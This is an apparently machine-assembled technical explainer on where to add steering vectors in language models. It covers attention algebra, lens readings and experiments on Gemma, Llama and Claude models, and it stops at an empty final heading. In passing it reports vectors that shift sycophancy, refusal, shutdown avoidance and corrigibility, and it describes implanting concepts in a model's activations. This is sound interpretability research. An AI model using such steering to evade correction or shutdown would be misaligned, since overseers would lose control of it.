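# Where to Add a Steering Vector: Arbitrary Token Positions versus Tokens That Carry the Concept

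## Additive steering, token positions and the workspace idea

Additive steering, also called activation steering or activation addition, changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to some of its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Depending on the vector, the output may become kinder, more compliant or more likely to mention weddings.

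Steering a model requires choosing the vector's direction and strength, and the layer and tokens at which to add it. The choice of tokens matters because the model has a separate activation for each token, and these activations hold different information. For example, the correct continuation of the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is Austin, which depends on an intermediate step, Texas, that the prompt doesn't mention. To make the model proceed as if Dallas were in California, one could add a vector at the Dallas token, at the final word, or at every token, and the results may differ.

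### The grid of layers and tokens

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads these vectors and adds its output to them. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) lays this computation out as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, with the input at the bottom and the last layer at the top. The paper studies Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model whose columns are 34 layers high and whose cells each hold 2,560 numbers. At the top of each column, the model predicts the next token by converting the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

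Each layer has a feedforward part, which works within a single column, and an attention part, which moves information between columns. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an edit to the cell at layer ℓ and position t can change only cells in higher layers, at position t or to its right.

The model predicts the next word from the top of the last column. An edit in an earlier column can affect that word only if attention in some higher layer carries the change across. During generation, an edit can also affect later words through the text itself, because the model appends each word it writes as a new column and starts that column from the bottom. Once an edit has changed one written word, the model generates everything after it from different text.

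### Adding a vector

In symbols, additive steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α the strength. Both are fixed in advance, so the same vector goes in whatever the text says and whatever h already contains.

Papers scale α differently, which makes their steering strengths hard to compare. Zahedi and colleagues multiply the vector by the length of the activation in the cell they edit, so at α = 1 the addition is as long as the activation. Others use a raw coefficient. The additions can be very large. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that their anger vector worked when it was nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. They estimate that about 90% of the residual stream at that point came from the vector rather than the prompt.

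The usual source of a direction is a difference of means. The experimenter collects pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest and match in everything else, records the activations at some layer L, and averages the differences:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

Here D is the set of pairs, p is a prompt, c₊ is a completion with the property, c₋ is a completion without it, and a(…) is the activation at layer L. Whatever the two texts share cancels out. Some researchers instead use the main axis of variation among the differences, or the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the two groups.

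All these recipes compute a steering vector from activations at a particular token, often the last one of each text, and then add it at other tokens in other texts. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a direction found at one token position means the same thing at another.

### Placements in use

A placement is the set of token positions that receive the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why steering works on some inputs and fails on others, and compares four placements from earlier research. A fifth category covers all more selective placements.

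- All prompt tokens: the vector goes into every column of the input and none of the output. Gao and colleagues use this as their standard setting.
- Last prompt token: the vector goes into the single column that produces the first word of the answer.
- All output tokens: each new token receives the vector as the model generates it, and the prompt stays clean.
- All tokens: prompt and output both receive it.
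- Chosen tokens: the experimenter picks positions by some rule. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), for instance, adds one and the same vector at the last few prompt tokens and the first few output tokens.

Here, global steering means intervening at every token of the prompt, the output or both. Anchored steering means intervening at certain tokens because they hold the concept to be changed, such as the token for Dallas. Steering only at the last prompt token is selective but not anchored, because that token is chosen for its position, whatever the prompt is about.

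Most of these methods also apply the same steering strength at every position they touch. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that earlier work steered either a single position or many positions with one shared coefficient, and proposes a separate strength for each token. It argues that a written instruction already acts like this uneven steering, since adding "be polite" to a prompt shifts the activations at some tokens more than at others.

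### Two early methods and their choice of position

Activation Addition, the 2023 method of Turner and colleagues, starts from a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter pads the shorter prompt with spaces so that both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. The result is a row of vectors, one for each token position in the pair. The experimenter multiplies these vectors by a coefficient and adds them to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first position. With the love-minus-hate vectors added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A wedding vector, added at its best layer, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

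Turner and colleagues added the steering vector at the front of the prompt as a convention for their experiments, not because they had found that concepts are located there. They noted that steering was stronger at later positions and that editing the last position broke the grammar. They also wrote that they had not examined how the method affects reasoning.

One of their "front" additions actually began several tokens into the prompt. They subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and added the result to a prompt about where people go to see the tower. GPT-2-XL then gave the Vatican as the destination. The two sentences differ only in their last word, and a token's activations do not depend on later tokens, so the added vector was zero at every position before that word. The example did not replicate on Llama-1-13B, so it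 is weak evidence about positions in either direction, but it shows that a vector's stated placement can differ from its actual one.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built each vector from hundreds of multiple-choice questions. They paired two copies of each question that differed only in the answer letter, A or B, one of which matched the behaviour under study. They averaged the activation differences at the position of that letter, then added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt and at no others.

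The method's first author gave a reason for not looking for a special position, which is that a vector averaged over a large dataset is less noisy than one from a single pair of prompts and captures the intended property more closely. On this view, there is less reason to expect the vector to work well at one particular token, and it is better thought of as tilting the model in general towards one class of outputs.

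That reasoning suits the behaviours Panickssery and colleagues studied, such as sycophancy, refusal and the wish to avoid being shut down. A tendency to flatter, for example, has no corresponding word in the prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector barely changed the multiple-choice results, from 0.63 to 0.60. But the model may represent a concept like Texas at one or two identifiable tokens, and if so, the argument for treating all positions alike no longer applies.

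### Reading a cell as words

Finding out which tokens hold Texas requires some way to read an activation. A lens does this by turning any cell of the grid into a ranked list of words. The older one, the logit lens, treats the cell as though it were already at the top of its column. It applies the model's own final normalisation and then the unembedding matrix W_U, the table that converts a finished vector into a score for each word:

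softmax(W_U norm(h))

This works well in the last layers, but in earlier layers it often gives gibberish because the format of the model's vectors varies with depth.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the change of format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduced it. Suppose one nudges the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The final-layer vector at the same position, and at every later position t′, moves in response. For a tiny nudge the response is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. That matrix differs from prompt to prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages it over source positions, over all later positions and over a thousand prompts:

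J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],  with t′ ≥ t

The lens then multiplies the cell by this matrix before the usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging is important because a single Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way one prompt uses the activation, and the average keeps the general part. The J-lens therefore lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts, though the model may never say them in the text at hand.

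Each word in the vocabulary also has a direction called a J-lens vector, which is the word's row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so sums of enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. The J-space contains only the activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. Given an ordinary activation, one finds the nearest point in the J-space and treats the remainder as lying outside it. The part inside never accounts for more than 10% of the variance at any layer. The claim that this small part is mainly responsible for silent reasoning rests on experiments with the model's unstated intermediate steps.

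An empty J-lens reading is poor evidence that a concept is absent. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, and in the Claude models its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Three ways to write to a cell

Adding a vector is the simplest edit, and it removes nothing. If a cell already holds Texas, adding California leaves it holding both, and the outcome depends on which one later layers pick up more strongly.

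A swap takes the old concept out first. In the version that Zahedi and colleagues use, with d_o and d_n as unit-length directions for the old and the new word,

h′ = h − (h·d_o) d_o + s |h·d_o| d_n

The product h·d_o measures how much of the old word the cell contains. The edit removes that amount and adds s times as much of the new word. The Claude study uses a similar edit that swaps the cell's coordinates along the two directions. Both edits leave the rest of the cell unchanged, and the change can be small. In *MicroLens*, the swaps of countries and products moved a cell by only 1–5% of its length.

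Activation patching replaces the entire activation at a given layer and token position. The experimenter runs a second prompt aligned token by token with the original, say with Japan in place of France, and copies its activation into the original run at the same layer and position. This brings in everything the model had computed at that token, including information from earlier tokens, so Zahedi and colleagues treat patching as the ceiling for what a swap can achieve.

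The size of the change a swap makes depends on how much of the old concept the cell contains. Where a cell contains no Texas, h·d_o is close to zero and the swap does almost nothing, so a swap applied at every position mainly changes the cells that hold the concept. Addition writes the same vector into every cell, whether or not the cell holds the concept. A successful swap at all positions therefore gives little reason to expect that adding a vector at all positions will also succeed.

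### Carrier tokens and the workspace role

A concept can be readable at a token where the model does not use it. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma two-hop questions, whose answers depend on an unstated intermediate fact, such as which state contains Dallas. The lens showed the intermediate fact at both the city token and the last token of the prompt, but edits showed that the model took it only from the city token. The lens can also miss a concept that the model uses. In prompts asking for the opposite of a word, the J-lens in the early layers did not show the word at its own token, yet patching that token changed the answer in 80% of cases.

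A carrier token is a token whose residual stream holds a concept that later computation reads from that position. We can establish this only by editing the residual stream, whether or not a lens can decode the concept.

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared store that all of them can read. The Claude study argues that the J-space does a similar job in language models, because the model can report its contents, call them up on instruction, and use them in many different computations. This argument is about directions in activation space and a band of layers, and the study does not sort tokens by whether they belong to the workspace.

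"Workspace role" is a working definition, not an established term, that applies the workspace idea to token positions. A position has a workspace role for a concept, over a range of layers, if a lens can read the concept there and later reasoning draws the concept from that position. In the two-hop questions, the city token has this role and the end of the prompt does not. In the opposites task, the word's own token carries the concept in the early layers but has no workspace role in them, judging by the J-lens. A role can also end in later layers, because once the concept has passed to later tokens, editing its original token is too late to affect them.

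The claim to be tested is that adding a fixed direction changes a model's reasoning only at token positions that have a workspace role. Under this claim, the role is necessary but not sufficient, so an addition at such a position may still fail because the direction is wrong or the strength is too low. A clear counterexample would be a vector that reliably redirects an inference when added at tokens without this role.

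The claim would be true by definition if "has a workspace role" just meant "adding the vector here changes the reasoning". To test it, an experimenter has to establish the role separately, by a lens reading together with a swap or a patch, and then try the addition. The role has to be established in the unedited run, because a strong enough vector may write a concept into a token that didn't hold it, and later tokens may then read it from there. In the Claude study, injecting the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout a user's message led the model to report lightning when asked about its thoughts. If those tokens were counted as having had a workspace role all along, no evidence could refute the claim.

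### What "altering reasoning" can mean

An edit can change an intermediate concept that the prompt never states. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When an edit replaces spider with ant, it answers 6, although the prompt names neither animal. Six is correct for an ant, which is good evidence that the model still performed the step from animal to number of legs, using the altered concept. The claim about workspace roles is mainly about this kind of change.

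An edit can also change the final answer without changing the model's inference. Steering the last token of a prompt about France towards "Tokyo" makes Gemma answer Tokyo, but the vector has raised the score of one word rather than made the model reason from Japan. Counting changed answers cannot distinguish this from the spider example. A good test checks whether the answer fits the substituted concept and, better still, whether answers to other questions about the concept also change.

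Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and steering can make that text longer, more hesitant or contain more double-checking. These are changes in style or length, and the conclusion may well stay the same.

Correctness is a separate matter, which researchers measure as accuracy on a set of problems. A steering vector can lower accuracy by garbling the text or raise it by making the model check its work more often, without replacing any particular concept in either case. The spider swap is meant to make the model answer incorrectly, since a spider has eight legs.

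## How a vector added at one position reaches the output

Attention carries a vector added at one position to later positions. How much of it arrives depends on how strongly later tokens attend to the edited token and on what they copy from it. For a single attention head, a few lines of algebra give the exact amount.

### What an attention head computes

The attention part of each layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head uses fixed matrices to compute three shorter vectors from the activation h_j at each token: a query q_j = W_Q h_j, a key k_j = W_K h_j and a value u_j = W_V h_j. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the head copies to the later token.

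For a reader at position i, the attention weight on token j and the head's output are

w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

o_i = Σ_j w_ij u_j

where d is the number of entries in a key. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one, and the output is a weighted average of the values. The head then adds this output, after one more matrix multiplication, to the reader's residual stream.

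### Adding the vector at one position

Suppose an experimenter adds αv at position p only, and a later token reads from p with attention weight w. The reader's query stays the same. The key at p moves by αW_K v, which changes its score by δ = α q_i·(W_K v)/√d, so the weight becomes

w′ = w e^δ / (1 − w + w e^δ)

The value at p moves by αW_V v. If ū is the attention-weighted average of all the other tokens' values, the head's output changes by

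o′ − o = w′ αW_V v + (w′ − w)(u_p − ū)

The term w′ αW_V v is the part of the added vector that the reader copies. The term (w′ − w)(u_p − ū) comes from the change in attention, which makes the reader copy more or less of what was already at p. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) gives the general formula for edits to any set of keys and values.

When w is small, w′ is roughly w e^δ, so both terms are small too. A token that later tokens barely attend to therefore has almost no influence on them. The exception is a vector that matches the reader's query well enough to draw attention to p. This takes a large change in score. For example, raising a weight from 0.02 to 0.5 requires e^δ to be 49.

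At position p itself, the residual stream carries the vector to later layers without attention. If p is the last token of the prompt, the vector can reach the prediction without any later token attending to p.

Attention is very uneven. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured it on mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following prompts that averaged about 250 tokens. In a typical head, fewer than 30 of those tokens received 80% of the attention. The other 220 or so shared the remaining 20%, or less than 0.1% each on average. A given head therefore barely attends to most positions picked at random, although another head may attend to them strongly.

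*One Token Can Be Enough* proves that, under mild conditions, changing the activation of one existing token can make an attention head produce exactly the output it would have produced with another token added to the prompt. The change to the token's key sets how much attention it receives, and the change to its value sets what it passes on. But the proof constructs a separate vector for each prompt and reader, and the match gets worse as the reader's query changes. An ordinary steering vector isn't tailored in this way, though the paper reports that the constructed vectors correlate strongly with difference-of-means directions.

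### Adding the vector at every position

Global steering shifts the reader's query as well as every key. Before division by √d, the new score is

(q_i + αW_Q v)·(k_j + αW_K v) = q_i·k_j + α q_i·W_K v + α W_Q v·k_j + α² W_Q v·W_K v

Neither α q_i·W_K v nor α² W_Q v·W_K v depends on j, so both raise the score of every token by the same amount. A softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs, and these terms cancel. Only α W_Q v·k_j, the product of the query's shift with each token's original key, can redistribute attention. Every value moves by αW_V v, and because the weights sum to one, the output is

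o′_i = Σ_j w′_ij u_j + αW_V v

Every position receives the full shift αW_V v, whichever tokens it attends to. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) prove both parts of this result in *DISCO*. Before anyone applied the cancellation to steering, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) showed in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* that a constant added to all keys has no effect and could be left out of the architecture.

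Global steering loses contrast between tokens, even though a later token that attends to Dallas receives at least as much of the added value as it would if the vector were at Dallas alone. Suppose a prompt mentions both Dallas and Boston and then asks about one of them. Adding a California vector only at Dallas creates a new difference between the two cities, which a later token can receive by attending to Dallas. Adding the same vector at every token shifts both cities alike, so the later token gets the same push towards California whichever city it attends to.

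Steering only the prompt is an intermediate case. When the model writes its answer, the shift in the prompt's keys multiplies the softmax term of every prompt token by the same factor. This can move attention between the prompt and the answer written so far, but it doesn't change the relative weights within the prompt. Each answer token also receives αW_V v multiplied by its total attention to the prompt. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) proves the equivalent result for image generators, where image tokens attend to a block of text tokens that have all received the same shift.

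Experiments suggest that the common value shift accounts for most of the effect of global steering. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (*What Drives Representation Steering?*, 2026) added a refusal vector at every token while holding all attention weights at their unsteered levels, and most of the effect on refusals remained. Holding the values at their unsteered levels removed far more of the effect. Torop and colleagues steered queries and values separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The text began to degrade at strengths three to eight times lower for values than for queries. When they added one vector to the input of attention, which shifts both, the text began to degrade at a strength close to that for values alone.

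These experiments concern truthfulness and tendencies such as refusal and power-seeking, for which applying the same steering at every token may be enough. They provide weaker evidence about questions that require the model to look up one particular token. Redistributing attention can also do harm. When Luo and colleagues steered only the queries, attention shifted away from the tokens that the heads had mainly relied on, and the shift grew with steering strength. They attribute much of the resulting loss in reasoning and retrieval to this shift.

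### A numerical example

Suppose αW_V v has length 10 and the addition does not change the attention weights (δ = 0). A later token has an attention weight of 0.6 on one token and 0.02 on another.

| Where the vector goes | Attention from the reader | Shift the reader receives | Strength needed to match steering everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly read token | 0.6 | 6 units | 1.7 times |
| Barely read token | 0.02 | 0.2 units | 50 times |
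| Every token | 1 in total | 10 units | 1 |

The same vector has 30 times the effect at the token that receives high attention as at the one that receives little. If adding the vector also raises the edited token's attention score by δ = 1, the attention weights become about 0.80 and 0.053, and the ratio falls to about 15.

The last column uses a rule from *One Token Can Be Enough* to calculate how strongly to steer at one position to match a vector added at several. The rule multiplies the original strength by the total attention on those several positions, then divides by the attention on the single position chosen. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the paper compared weak steering at 128 tokens with stronger steering at one. Of the strengths tried, the predicted one gave the closest match in the head's output.

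### Normalisation and rotary position encoding

The algebra above leaves out two parts of a real model. One is RMSNorm, a step before attention in which most current models divide each activation by its root-mean-square size. This rescales the added vector by a different factor at each token. When Cheng and colleagues include this step in the derivation, the value shift keeps its direction but varies in size from one reader to another, and the shared key terms no longer cancel exactly. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studies steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, ignores normalisation in its derivation and calls this a strong assumption.

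Normalisation also limits the effect of a stronger vector. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, it makes up about 0.71 of the normalised activation's length. Making it 50 times longer raises that share only to about 1, a gain of 41%, and shrinks the token's original content to almost nothing. A model with RMSNorm therefore cannot reach the 50-fold increase in the table unless the vector also increases attention to the token.

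Rotary position encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that attention can depend on the distance between tokens. A vector added to the residual stream enters before this rotation, so the shared key shift ends up pointing in a slightly different direction at each token, and the cancellation is again only approximate. The values do not rotate, so the value shift does not change. Torop and colleagues omit rotary encoding from their proof and say that their argument extends to it with minor changes.

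### Three factors for the whole model

A single attention head is only a small part of the route. A token that the last position doesn't attend to can still affect the output if an intermediate token attends to it and the last position attends to that intermediate token. Feedforward layers transform the vector along the way. The layer where the vector is added also matters, because an edit comes too late if later tokens have already read the concept.

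The effect through all these paths together is a derivative. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how much a small addition changes the total probability of words that express a concept. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next word, and let r be a list with a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The probability of the concept is then the sum of p over the marked words. Let J be the Jacobian from the edited activation to the logits, the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. Unlike the matrix in the J-lens, this J belongs to a single prompt and is not an average over many. Adding a small vector v changes the logits by about Jv, and the probability of the concept changes by about

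Cov_p(r, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Here the covariance, standard deviations and correlation run over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability.

**Capacity**, σ_p(Jv), is how much the addition changes the logits relative to one another, regardless of which words' logits go up. If later tokens barely attend to the edited position, Jv is close to zero at their outputs, and so is the capacity. This is how the attention weights in the example above enter the formula.

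At the median, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Shafran and Geva use this finding to train better steering directions, which they call causal probes. The effect of adding a vector was largest on the current prediction and shrank over predictions up to 16 tokens later.

**Responsiveness**, σ_p(r), depends only on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is m, it equals √(m(1−m)), which is 0.5 when m is 50%, about 0.1 when m is 1%, and about 0.01 when m is 0.01%. A concept that is very unlikely at this point in the text is hard to promote, and one that is already almost certain has little room to rise. While the steered text remained reasonably fluent, the 2.5% of tokens most likely before steering received about 94.5% of the increase in probability.

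**Alignment**, Corr_p(r, Jv), measures how well the words the vector promotes match the intended concept. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the vector suppresses the concept it should promote. Shafran and Geva computed the most effective direction for the same concept in different contexts. In most of the models, these directions had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in later layers. A direction taken from one context reached at most 40% of the best available alignment in another. A fixed vector that works well at one position may therefore have poor alignment at the next.

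For a given output word, responsiveness is the same wherever the experimenter adds the vector, so the choice of position can change the first-order effect only through capacity and alignment.

### Testing the factors on ordinary text

The main experiment tested 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, on one model from each of four families (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). For each concept, a language model wrote sentences that expressed it and neutral sentences, and the steering direction was the difference between the means of the two sets. Tokens that appeared in the concept's sentences but never in the neutral ones counted as the concept's words.

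Shafran and Geva then took 16,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. They added each direction at one of the last eight positions and measured the change in the concept's probability at the final position. Within each model, layer and concept, they labelled the top quarter of values for each factor high and the bottom quarter low, and compared all eight combinations of high and low.

Adding the vector promoted the concept most when capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high. Low capacity alone reduced this effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, adding the vector could make the concept less likely. When all three were low, adding it had practically no effect.

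For very small additions the product formula is a mathematical identity, so some of this pattern had to appear. The experiment shows that the pattern also holds for additions of ordinary size, and that cases where only one factor is low are common (26–31% of the samples compared). Every edit fell within the last eight tokens, so the experiment gives little evidence about more distant positions. In a long prompt, the token that carries a concept may be much further back.

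### The box example

Capacity and alignment can favour different positions, as in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Shafran and Geva added a direction for green at each position in turn and computed its first-order effect on the probability that the next word is "green".

The last token has the highest capacity, as expected, because its column makes the prediction. But the green direction has an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven positions earlier. The effect is 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the last token.

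These figures imply a value for the capacities. With responsiveness equal, the ratio of the two effects is

(0.88 × capacity at "green") / (0.14 × capacity at the last token) = 3.2

so the last token has about 1.96 times the capacity of "green". Shafran and Geva describe its capacity as more than three times that of earlier positions. That cannot be true of "green" itself, because the effect there would then be at most about 2.1 times larger. The description may fit the other earlier tokens.

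The example partly supports anchored steering, since the vector has more influence at a token that already holds the concept than at the position that produces the answer. But Box A is blue, so the addition strengthens a distractor and makes the wrong answer, "green", more likely, without improving the model's reasoning. Changing the premise would mean editing the word "blue", where the prompt gives Box A's colour, and checking whether the model then answers "green" because it takes Box A to be green.

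### Choosing positions by their predicted effect

The same calculation can choose where to steer. For every position i in the text so far, one computes

R_i = Cov_p(r, J_i v)

where J_i is the Jacobian from position i to the next word's logits. Shafran and Geva had the models continue neutral openings and, before each new token, added the vector at the quarter of positions with the highest R. They compared this with steering the lowest quarter and a random quarter, so the number of steered positions was the same in all three conditions. A language model judged how clearly each text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of those two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

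| Model | Random quarter | Highest predicted effect | Lowest predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Choosing the highest positions beat choosing at random in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44.2% on average. Choosing the lowest reduced the score by 15.5% on average and did worse than random in 80% of the combinations. Most of the gain came from higher ratings for how clearly the text expressed the concept, which rose in all four models. In Gemma, that rating doubled from 0.13 to 0.26, while fluency fell from 0.91 to 0.88. Scores varied widely between concepts, with standard deviations of about 0.15, but the highest positions had a consistent advantage across models.

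This is good evidence that position matters even when the vector and the number of edits stay the same. A vector can still have an effect at poorly chosen positions, since the concept rating in Qwen was 0.25 for the lowest positions and 0.26 for random ones. The test does not include steering at every position, so it can't show whether steering a well-chosen quarter of them would work better.

Using R as a guide also takes a lot of computation, because it requires derivatives for every position at every step. R depends on the text so far, so the best positions for one word may not be the best for the next.

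The larger limitation is that these measurements all concern the probability of words associated with a concept, not whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A closer test of reasoning would add a California vector at "Dallas" and let r mark only "Sacramento", so that the model had to get from the state to its capital itself.

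## Evidence that reasoning runs through verbalizable concepts

An experimenter can test what a model reasons with by changing a step that the model never writes down and checking whether its conclusion changes to match. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran many experiments of this kind for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main tests also covered the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

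### Swapping an unstated step

Gurnee and colleagues tested all three models on 50 two-hop questions like the one about the animal that spins webs. For each question, they swapped the J-lens coordinates of the intermediate concept with those of another, randomly chosen concept from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

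Swaps could also change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it. Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been choosing earlier words to suit the planned one. Another prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "long" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

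The swap might work by inserting the answer directly, since related words tend to have similar vectors and the vector for ant might contain a little of "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers themselves, at different ranges of layers. If the intermediate concept's vector worked only because it contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median.

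An arithmetic experiment is a stronger reply. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers. Replacing 21 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5 made 133 far more likely, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 instead favoured 70, which is 63 + 7. The vector for 63 was the same in both cases, so an answer hidden in the vector can't explain the different results. Later layers must have applied the remaining steps to the new number.

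But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result into it.

### The part of a vector that does the work

J-lens vectors are unusual steering directions, so Gurnee and colleagues also built a difference-of-means vector for each intermediate concept. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically held 10–15% of the variance, or a little over a third of the vector's length.

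They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop questions, using one part of the vector at a time.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the difference-of-means vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

In the last condition, they swapped the remainder but held the intermediate's J-space coordinates at their values from the unedited run. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that swapping the remainder usually worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

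This control is slightly less conclusive than it looks, because holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept there at full strength. The 6% therefore shows that the remainder seldom overrides what is in the J-space, but the remainder could still have some effect in an ordinary run.

The pattern was sharper when the model only had to report a concept. Asked to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer, and after a swap it said rugby. The J-space part of a concept's vector accounted for 6–7% of the variance in these tests. Swapping that part brought the new item into the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the vector and 88% for J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the edits to the same size, so a weaker edit doesn't explain the 5% result.

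For additive steering, this means a vector can separate two concepts well and still point mostly in directions that have little effect on inference. Such a vector could fail even when added at the right token.

### A concept injected into the user's message

One experiment used plain addition. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. They also started its reply for it, with a claim that it had found one. With nothing injected, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens already showed "elephant" in the user's message, at the comma after "If so", which suggested that the model was taking its answer from there.

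They then added J-lens vectors, including the one for lightning, to the user's message. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected concept in most trials. The lightning vector affected the output only when the model came to name the thought, and did not make it write "lightning" earlier in its reply. Steering the last token towards "Tokyo" immediately raises that word's score, whereas here the concept stayed available until the model used it at a later token.

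Gurnee and colleagues identified some of the attention heads that carry the concept from the user's message to the reply. They examined the weights of every head in the middle layers and selected the 1% that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and most faithfully. Switching those heads off cut the rate at which the model reported the injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't reduce it.

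The experiment is weaker evidence about position than it could be, because the main text describes an injection at one earlier token, while the figure caption describes an injection at every token of the user's message. The model also only has to name the implanted thought and doesn't have to infer anything from it.

### Workspace loading

If the J-space works as a shared store, one edit should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in the J-space on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Sonnet 4.5 answered for China each time. They extended the test to countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question per category and twelve swaps per kind.

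The new answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer.

A measure called workspace loading predicted which swaps would work. It is the average cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector v_c in the unedited run:

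loading(c) = mean over t of cos(h_t, v_c)

Here t indexes the token that names the concept and the token at which the model answers. Countries had the highest loading and number words had the lowest.

This relationship arises partly because a swap makes only a small edit when loading is low. That may be why doubling the strength made 25 failed trials succeed. The size of an additive edit doesn't depend on loading, so loading may predict the success of additive steering less well. The measure averages two positions, so we can't use it to determine which one the model used.

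Low loading has two other possible causes. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words. This kind of mismatch certainly occurs for names that span several tokens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", and swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" doesn't change that. Gurnee and colleagues then built vectors for whole names, using passages that lead up to each name, and swapping those changed the answer to "German".

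### Tasks that use a concept without the J-space

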